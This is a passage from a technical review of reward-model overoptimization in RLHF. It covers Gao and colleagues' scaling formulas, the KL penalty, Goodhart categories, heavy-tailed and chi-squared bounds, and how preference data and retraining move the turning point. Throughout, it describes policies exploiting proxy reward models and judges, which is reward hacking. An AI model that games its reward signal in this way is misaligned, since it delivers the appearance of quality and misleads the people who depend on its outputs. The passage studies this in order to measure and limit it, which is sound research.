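Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores accurately. The 60-fold increase in $n$ raised $d$ by only 30 percent, from 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation was shorter than the increase in $n$ suggests.

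The team used an easier test for the reinforcement learning formula, fitting its constants to the early part of each run and checking the resulting curve against the rest. They had already chosen the formula by looking at complete runs, so the test shows that the constants can be estimated early but is weaker evidence that the formula is right.

### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Policies could be optimized further against larger proxies before quality fell. The constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and $b$ fell as proxies grew under both methods. For reinforcement learning, the team could use the same $a$ for every proxy and vary only $b$.

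Small changes in $b$ greatly change the reinforcement learning turning point, because $b$ appears in an exponent. In the example with $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the turning point from 106 to 403 nats, and raising it to 0.35 moves it to 41. The same proportional changes would move the best-of-n turning point by less than a factor of 1.5. This makes the reinforcement learning turning point hard to predict, although errors reduce the gain less than they otherwise would because the curve is flat near its peak. A developer who assumed $b = 0.3$ when the true value was 0.35 would stop at 106 nats, more than twice the best distance, and lose about 16 percent of the possible gain.

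The number of comparisons mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them brought little gold reward. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. To check whether too few training steps explained the poor results from small datasets, the team compared one pass through 8,000 comparisons with four passes through 2,000. The first proxy reached a test loss of 0.655, where lower is better and chance is 0.693. The second reached only 0.684, barely better than the 0.686 from a single pass through 2,000, so repeating the same comparisons did not make up for having fewer of them.

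Larger proxies did not cross the threshold noticeably earlier than small ones. Gao and colleagues reported that some other internal findings contradicted this, so it may be specific to their setup. They also suspected that any two proxies with the same test loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data. This would help developers, since test loss is easy to measure, but the team found only weak support for it. They also found no simple rule for how $a$ and $b$ depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tries to fill this gap.

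### A larger policy

Gao and colleagues compared their usual policy with one of 6 billion parameters, using proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy therefore did not seem to find the proxies' errors sooner, though a more capable policy might be expected to.

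The team tested only two sizes and said this was a weak basis for a general rule, but other researchers have relied on the result. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for instance, cites it to justify experiments on a policy of only 410 million parameters.

Later evidence on the effect of policy size is mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained against a weak AI judge that checked medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of criteria that the judge credited but a separate reference panel said were not met grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes, which agrees with Gao and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues, however, found a strong size effect. Their 1-billion-parameter policy overoptimized almost immediately, while their 6.9-billion-parameter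 policy held up better. But a policy trained by DPO also serves as its own reward model, so this difference could again be the benefit of a larger proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the clearest sign that large policies reach the peak sooner. The policies wrote short stories, and the proxies were language models that picked the better of two stories, some after reasoning in writing and others at once. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge provided the gold ratings. Against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and the 4-billion one near step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the recorded runs ended at about step 460. Against a judge that answered at once, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked only at step 450, and its peak was higher than that of any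 smaller policy.

These results do not directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues, because Raychev's team located the peaks in training steps and Gao's team located them in nats. A large policy may move further per step, although in Gao's own runs the 6-billion-parameter policy moved less in the same number of steps. For now, it is unsafe to assume that a step count that worked for a small policy will suit a larger one.

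### Reinforcement learning spends more KL

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Best-of-n only picks from responses sampled from the reference policy, while each reinforcement learning update starts from the previously updated policy, so changes accumulate. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly linearly.

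Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion, and got qualitatively similar curves. They stopped best-of-n at 12,500 draws, which is a KL divergence of 8.4 nats from the initial policy, while some of their PPO runs went past 150 nats.

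Gao and colleagues found that gold reward followed similar paths under reinforcement learning and best-of-n when plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later overtook best-of-n and peaked at a higher gold score.

KL divergence compares badly across methods, but in an online discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues gave two reasons for using it: earlier work had used it, and it strictly limits how much a policy's output probabilities can change. When asked about using entropy instead, a measure of how varied the policy's responses are, they said that it usually falls at a roughly constant rate during training but fluctuates more than KL divergence. They therefore expected a similar graph with more noise and a worse fit.

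### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers use the KL penalty to guard against reward hacking, but Gao and colleagues found that it affected gold reward about the same way as training without a penalty and stopping early. They ran PPO with several penalty weights, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A heavier penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty.

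At the same distance, penalized policies had higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but no more gold reward. This puzzled a reader in the online discussion, because it means that the two kinds of policy differ but happen to earn the same gold score. Gao and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they guessed that a penalized run takes many more steps to cover the same distance, and that the policy uses the extra steps to exploit the proxy further.

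They also said they trusted this result less than the others in the paper. It had reappeared in other environments but not under some other training settings. They had judged the equivalence from overlapping curves and had no data on the distance between a penalized policy and an early-stopped one. PPO is another complication because it has a built-in limit on how far each update can move from the most recent policy. This limit also slows the growth of KL divergence from the reference policy, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, for reasons they did not know.

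Later experiments have not settled the question, but they make the result look less general. Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimization with a penalty alone, at a weight of 0.2, but the policy ended up much worse than it could have been. That is roughly what one would expect if the penalty only stops training early, in this case too early. Raychev and colleagues likewise got their highest gold ratings with the weakest regularization. Lowering its weight from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo points. These runs lasted only 260 steps, and the policies may not have reached the point where further optimization lowers the gold rating. If they had not, regularization could only make them worse.

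The best evidence against the early-stopping view comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained policies of three sizes to follow instructions and used GPT-4.1 Nano to supply the preferences and judge the final answers. They stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, and tuned the penalty strength for each size.

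| Policy size | Win rate before RL | After RL without a penalty | After RL with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

If a penalty did nothing except stop training early, the last two columns should be about equal. The same model provided the preferences and the verdicts, but this caveat applies to both columns.

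In a separate experiment, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the reference policy in the penalty with the current policy at regular intervals, as DeepSeek did when training R1. For a 1-billion-parameter policy writing summaries, this raised the win rate from 62 to 78 percent, and no fixed penalty weight reached the same gold scores. Gold reward at a given distance therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on the reward model. Many developers have dropped the penalty for tasks where fixed rules score the answers, as Ackermann and colleagues note, but have kept it for learned rewards.

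### What a gold model cannot stand in for

The main limitation of the simulation is that gold scores can differ from human judgment, as a sample question in the paper's appendix shows. The question is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the 12-million-parameter proxy picked the right answer, "A sponge," which got a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws it picked a muddled description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000 draws it picked an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55. A person would surely have preferred the sponge, so the simulation records an improvement between ten and 30,000 draws even though the answer got worse. Gold scores on a single question vary widely, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

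Gao and colleagues described three gaps in the online discussion. A reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those in its training data, it fits even the training data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people really want. Their experiments measure the first two. The third, they wrote, "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty" of giving an AI system the right objective. Wen and colleagues' study shows an example of the third gap, because their evaluators accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained. A simulated gold model would not have revealed this problem.

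The simulation is likely to understate the problem even for the first two gaps. The published conference version of the paper adds that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. All the models in the study used the GPT-3 architecture, and the largest proxy was half the size of the gold model. Large proxies may therefore look more robust than they are because they share some mistakes with the gold model, an advantage they would not have with a human rater. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by taking their gold model and proxies from different model families.

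Raychev and colleagues' results show how much can depend on the choice of gold model. Their gold judge, which answered without reasoning first, agreed with readers' votes on 79 percent of pairs of human-written stories. By its ratings, proxies that also answered without reasoning trained better policies than reasoning proxies in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the team showed stories from two of these comparisons to a different, much larger judge, it preferred those from the policies trained with non-reasoning proxies in only 42 of 80 cases, close to a coin flip. Of the stories they examined from one of the highly rated policies, 94 percent began with the same line. A judge that reads two stories at a time is unlikely to notice this repetition, though someone who read ten would.

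The simulated labels in the original study were also cleaner than human ones, since the gold model always gave consistent labels. Coste and colleagues flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters and still found overoptimization. Gao and colleagues ran their main experiments on InstructGPT's prompts with mostly default PPO settings, though they saw visually similar curves on WebGPT's task. They advised against extrapolating their results to future models that might deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their own models were too weak to do.

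Finally, the team could not find a good formula for the proxy score. For best-of-n, the scores curve slightly, so a straight line in $d$ fitted poorly even though it looked right. For both methods, curves fitted to short distances underestimated proxy scores at longer ones. This limits the practical use of the results, because the proxy score is what a developer can see during training. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from gold scores, so a developer cannot calculate the turning point from either formula without some gold measurements.

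## What theory says about the shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues chose their formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. Theory does explain part of the shape by showing why gains should be nearly linear in the square root of the KL divergence, and which kinds of proxy error can bend that line downward. Each result depends on an assumption about how the proxy's errors behave.

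### The square-root bound

Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and the optimized policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$ nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that optimization can then raise the average reward by at most $s\sqrt{2K}$.

The proof starts from a general inequality. For any function $f$ of the response,

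$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{f}\right]$$

Now let $f = t(r - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the reference policy's average reward and $t$ is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the last term equals $t^2 s^2/2$. Dividing everything by $t$ gives

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t s^2}{2}$$

This holds for every $t$, so the best bound comes from the $t$ that minimizes the right side, $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$. The two terms are then equal and add up to $s\sqrt{2K}$.

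A policy can reach this limit when rewards are normally distributed. Multiplying each response's probability by $e^{tr}$ and rescaling shifts the reward distribution upward by $t s^2$, with a KL divergence of $t^2 s^2/2$ nats from the original policy. The resulting policy also maximizes the RLHF objective when the penalty weight $\lambda$ is $1/t$. Best-of-n comes close to the limit. At $n = 1{,}000$, or 5.9 nats, the bound is $3.44s$, and the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average $3.24s$ above the mean.

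Bai and colleagues had guessed that their straight line might be an upper limit on reward at a given distance. The bound confirms this for normally distributed rewards, for large shifts as well as small ones. It requires the upper tail of the reward distribution to be no heavier than a normal one. It also holds for a reward confined to a range of width $w$, with $w/2$ in place of $s$. A reward with a heavier tail can rise faster.

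The bound applies to both gold and proxy reward, but it is only an upper limit, so gold reward can fall while the bound keeps rising.

### Why best-of-n moves less far than its formula implies

For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate the divergence $K$ as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which can overstate it. The derivation assumes that every response has negligible probability and so occupies a single rank $u$, where best-of-n multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. But a common response covers an interval of ranks. Best-of-n can't favor the top of that interval over the bottom, because both are the same response, so the formula includes some divergence that doesn't occur. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula never understates the divergence, assuming a finite set of responses and no ties in reward.

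In the three-response example, the exploit covers the top 2 percent of ranks. At $n = 64$ it wins 72.6 percent of the time and the good answer wins nearly all the rest, so the true divergence is

$$0.726 \log \frac{0.726}{0.02} + 0.274 \log \frac{0.274}{0.49} \approx 2.45 \text{ nats}$$

The formula gives 3.17. It keeps growing without bound, but the true value can never exceed $\log(1/0.02)$, or 3.9 nats, the value when the policy always gives the exploit.

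The formula's error is tiny for long answers. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is off by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. The error matters more for short factual questions. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at about $n = 20$ for the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Published curves that rely on the formula therefore understate how much best-of-n gains per nat. Correcting them would slightly widen the gap that Gao and colleagues reported between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

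### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The square-root bound describes how far reward can rise, but not how optimizing a proxy can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of failure, which often occur together.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score | A team drafts basketball players on height alone |
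| Extremal | Optimization reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds | A reward model learns that longer answers are better from data without any very long answers |
| Causal | Proxy and goal rise together for some other reason, so pushing up the proxy does nothing for the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information |
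| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because typical outputs show no sign of them.

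Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two kinds. In the first, the proxy is too simple, and terms it leaves out become important at the extremes. In the second, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes past some point. The measurement may fail, as when a gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, or the world may behave differently, as when the link between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. A larger or better-trained reward model should help with the first kind. Gao and colleagues interpret the steady fall of $b$ in larger proxies as this kind of improvement. They attribute most of the $b$ term to extremal failure and treat the gap between the slope of the proxy score and $a$ as the amount of regressional failure.

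### Why independent noise never reverses the gain

The simplest regressional case is a proxy equal to true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normal, the expected quality of a response with proxy score $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When $X$ and the proxy are jointly normal, the expected value of $X$ is a linear function of the proxy score. The slope is the covariance of $X$ with the proxy, divided by the proxy's variance. Because the noise is independent of $X$, that covariance equals $\mathrm{Var}(X)$. The slope is therefore always positive, and expected quality rises with the proxy score however large the noise.

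The square-root bound converts this into a curve. For the policy that gets the most proxy reward from $K$ nats,

$$\text{gain in gold reward} = \rho \, s \sqrt{2K}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of true quality and $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and quality under the reference policy. This is a straight line in the square root of $K$, and noise only lowers its slope. When noise and quality vary equally, for instance, best-of-1,000 picks a response whose proxy score is $4.6s$ above average. Half of that lead, $2.3s$, is real. A developer would get less than the proxy promised, but would never lose by optimizing further.

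Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, so they concluded that either their proxies' errors were not independent normal noise or another kind of Goodhart failure had occurred.

### Errors that depend on the response

Gao and colleagues expected the fall in quality to come mainly from extremal failure, in which the policy's responses drift away from the reward model's training data. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model fits this account because it had seen few heavily optimized summaries.

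A proxy can also leave out something that matters. Gao and colleagues cite a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which, under certain conditions, a proxy that omits some features leads to unlimited loss, whatever the optimization method. This can happen when features compete for a limited resource. In a summary of at most 48 tokens, for example, every token used for a feature that scores well is unavailable for one that the reward model leaves out. If the two did not compete, the omitted feature might stay as it was.

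Quality can decline even when the proxy's errors are unbiased. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals true quality for responses whose quality is below −1 or above 1. Between those values, it adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so it is still right on average at every level of quality.

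If a developer keeps only the responses that score above some threshold and raises it step by step, average quality climbs to about 0.74 after 1.1 nats of selection. Then it falls, to about 0.31 after 3.5 nats. Excellent responses get only the score they deserve, while some mediocre ones get a much higher score by luck, so a high enough threshold selects mostly lucky mediocre responses. (Kwa and colleagues say that quality ends at 0. In fact it creeps back up toward 1, the top of the mediocre range, but it takes tens of nats to regain its earlier peak.)

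The signal-plus-noise formula assumes that the reward model's errors are small on average and independent of the response being judged. A reward model that judges strange responses less reliably than ordinary ones violates the independence assumption, even if it doesn't systematically favor them.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues' main result concerns heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $T$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $T$ grows. When the reward is heavy-tailed, $\mathbb{E}[e^{tr}]$ is infinite for every positive $t$, so the inequality behind the square-root bound gives no finite limit.

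A KL limit doesn't help either when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the error exceeds $T$ with probability $T^{-3}$. The reference policy then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such errors in 1 percent of its responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises average proxy reward by about 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If the reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, no policy within 0.15 nats of the reference could raise the average by even half a point.

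The policy can do better still by using larger errors less often. If it produces errors above 100,000 in one response out of 10,000, the average gain is again 15 points but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. In general, raising the probability of an error above $T$ to $c/T$ gains at least about $c$ points and costs at most about

$$\frac{c}{T}\,\log \frac{1}{P(\text{error} > T)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $T$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as $T$ increases. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily large, the policy can reach any level of proxy reward under any positive limit on KL divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, it hardly changes, because nearly all of the policy's responses are ordinary.

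Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality instead rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops this distinction without assuming that errors are independent of quality.

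The heavy-tailed theorem shows that harmful policies exist within a KL budget, but training may not find them. To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues studied two open ones, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. A search for adversarial text found a response that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats. That change would raise average reward by about 0.02.

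So heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues themselves think dependence between error and quality explains it better. Developers can also rule out heavy-tailed rewards by capping the score, but a cap is a problem where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

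### Chi-squared divergence and coverage

KL divergence misses rare, extreme errors because it charges little for making a very rare response slightly less rare. The chi-squared divergence charges far more:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

The heavy-tailed policy that moved 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

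Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this measure to guarantee a minimum level of true reward. They assume only that proxy and true reward have a correlation $\rho$ above zero on the reference policy's responses. With each gain in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

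In standardized units, the proxy equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an error term uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of that error term by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting the error's largest possible contribution from the proxy gain leaves $\rho$ times the smallest possible true gain. The argument does not assume independence or normal tails.

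Best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ when no single response is common, so this divergence grows roughly as $n/2$ while KL grows as $\log n$. With normal proxy scores and a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$, the guaranteed gain rises to 0.71 standard deviations near $n = 9$ and falls to zero by $n = 60$. Under independent normal noise with the same correlation, the actual gain at $n = 60$ would be about 2.1 standard deviations. The guarantee is much lower because it allows for the worst possible errors, so the point where it reaches zero does not predict where quality starts to fall.

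Coverage, a closely related idea, describes how much probability the reference policy gives to the responses that a better policy would choose. One standard measure is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over responses from the better policy $\pi$, which equals $1 + \chi^2$. When coverage is poor, a reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the better policy's responses. If its average squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ under the reference policy, it can be off by $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ on responses that turn up once in $N$ draws, and best-of-$N$ is likely to find them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that in a worst case of this sort, best-of-$N$ falls short of the best policy by at least about $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$.

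One explanation for a turning point is that, under normally distributed rewards, the gain from best-of-$N$ grows only as $\sqrt{\log N}$, while the possible harm from concentrated errors grows as $\sqrt{N}$ and eventually exceeds the gain. But in the proof the errors are exactly where they do the most damage, and real errors may be spread more evenly.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the two penalties in language-model training, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. Gold reward started at 16.37 and, without a penalty, fell to 9.16. It reached 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. That difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs, which was 0.27, although the chi-squared runs were more consistent.

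For agents that act over many steps, what the penalty compared mattered more than its formula. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies with a KL penalty on individual actions scored −73.4, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72.6, because small changes in each dose added up to very different blood sugar levels. Penalizing differences in the situations the policy encountered and the actions it took in them raised the score to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response per prompt.

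### What any imperfect reward implies

Skalse and colleagues defined an "unhackable" proxy in 2022 as one where a policy change that raises proxy reward can never lower true reward. Such a proxy would be safe under any amount of optimization, whereas any penalty leaves some risk. But as Laidlaw and colleagues recount, only a proxy that matches the true reward up to scale meets this standard. Expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy does each thing, and unless two linear functions point the same way, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. This result assumes the policy is free to move in every direction. It rules out perfect safety but doesn't establish how far a developer can optimize a good proxy before quality falls.

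As Aouad and colleagues describe, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used similar geometry to explain when true reward starts to fall. All possible policies can be pictured as a solid with flat faces, and each reward as a direction in space. Inside the solid, an optimizer can move straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the optimizer reaches a face, it has to slide along it, which may lower true reward. This gives a rule for early stopping. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most $\alpha$, true reward keeps rising as long as the optimizer's path stays within $90^\circ - \alpha$ of the proxy's direction. The rule relies on this assumed limit, which developers would have to estimate from some measurement of true reward.

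*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment perfectly and fully optimizes a fixed reward based on outcomes alone. The paper derives a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences the reward must contain to keep the agent's performance above a safety threshold. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is one divided by the greatest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The bound includes the second factor because the agent needs alternatives if a safe outcome is unreachable.

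Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, optimizing an unrelated reward would give about 0.01, and no policy can make any single outcome more likely than one in a million. The reward must then contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the designer's preferences. A comparison between two responses provides at most one bit, so 100,000 comparisons would by themselves provide less than 5% of that.

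The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones, but real reward models generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of equally valued outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays huge because a group may be no easier to reach than a single outcome. This is doubtful for broad groups. An agent that runs a power grid can surely keep the lights on more reliably than it can produce any one exact sequence of events, so the bound shrinks.

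Goldilocks' Law is a more hopeful result. If a reward carries any information at all, there is a proxy and a limited amount of optimization that together do better than the best policy chosen without any information. The proof assumes that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite, and that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. It shows only that such a proxy exists, so a developer still has to measure whether a particular reward model is one and how hard to optimize it.

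## What moves the turning point: preference data, retraining, ensembles and audits

A change to training may let the policy move further from the reference policy before quality falls, or raise the best quality the policy reaches. Or it may only slow the policy down, so that the same rise and fall takes more steps. Gao and colleagues interpreted the KL penalty this way. To tell these effects apart, an experiment has to measure gold reward past its peak both with and without the change, and few do so completely.

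### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons withstand optimization better, but they had no formula for how much better. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The budget part of this formula is the square-root bound. For the data part, Aouad and colleagues assume a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The policy must pick a relevant response using the results of $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses.

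Those comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The policy knows nothing about the rest of the pool, so a pick from there earns $\mu$ on average. At best, then, the policy finds the highest reward among the relevant responses that appear in the data, and there are at most $2pM$ of these on average. Let $Z$ be the lead of that best response over $\mu$, or zero if none is ahead. For any positive $t$, $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(r-\mu)}$ over these responses. Each term in the sum averages $e^{t^2s^2/2}$, so

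$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le (1 + 2pM)\,e^{t^2 s^2/2} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t s^2}{2}$$

The second step takes logarithms and uses Jensen's inequality. The result is the expression from the square-root bound with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, and the best choice of $t$ again gives

$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

A policy can get fairly close to this ceiling. If the comparisons cover every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, they determine the full ranking of those responses, and the policy can pick the highest-ranked relevant one. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the gain is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$. Noisy labels reduce the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee, but not how fast it grows.

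The recommended budget $K$ is about $\log(pM)$ nats, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one allows more optimization than the comparisons can support. With 100,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the recommended budget is 11.5 nats, and ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats. But nobody knows $p$ for a real model, and with $p = 0.01$ the budget drops to 6.9 nats. The rule also suits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning, which needs far more nats for the same gain.

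The proxy in the theorem is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the data, and optimizing such an estimate never lowers expected gold reward. In this model, optimizing past $\log(pM)$ nats neither helps nor harms. Real reward models are less accurate, so exceeding that budget can lower gold reward in practice.

To test how the amount of preference data affects the peak, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n for values of $n$ up to 8,192 (8.0 nats) and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$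 and 57.1 percent for $M$ itself.

Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0 percent. When the team simulated disagreement among raters, which flipped about a third of the labels, plain $\log M$ did slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxies, at 95.4 percent compared with 95.1. The square root's advantage was clearest for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The two formulas are hard to separate because $\log M$ only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Returns diminish steeply under both. With the square-root formula, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by about 40 percent.

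Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They tried only best-of-n and a reweighting of the same 8,192 responses that imitates an ideal form of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. All the labels came from the gold model rather than from people. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so a larger $M$ always meant more varied prompts too. The fits concern the height of the peak, so they support the advice about $K$ only indirectly. If $p$ were 1, the recommended budget would pass 8.0 nats at about 3,000 comparisons, and for most of the datasets it would lie beyond the range they searched.

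*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) also found that the amount of preference data matters. It measured the share of the gain in proxy reward that had no matching gain in gold reward. At $n = 64$, this share fell from 42 percent for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 25 percent with 20,000 and 17 percent with 80,000. Whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family changed the share by at most 2.7 percentage points. More comparisons therefore slowly raise the peak. They probably also move the turning point outward, but nobody has established how far.

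### Retraining during optimization

Developers can also collect comparisons in rounds. After some optimization, raters compare responses from the current policy, and the developer trains a new reward model that has seen the kind of output it will have to score. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence) in $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. A single round gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and $k$ of them add up to

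$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Retraining thus adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold reward at any distance $d$. Setting the slope to zero shows that the turning point, measured in $d$, moves out by a factor of $k$ and the peak becomes $k$ times as high. With the earlier illustrative values, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, four rounds would move the turning point from 106 to about 1,700 nats.

The prediction is too optimistic to take literally, because it assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. As $k$ grows, it also applies the formula to ever shorter distances, where the formula probably fails. Gao and colleagues expected the benefit to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, which they left for others to find.

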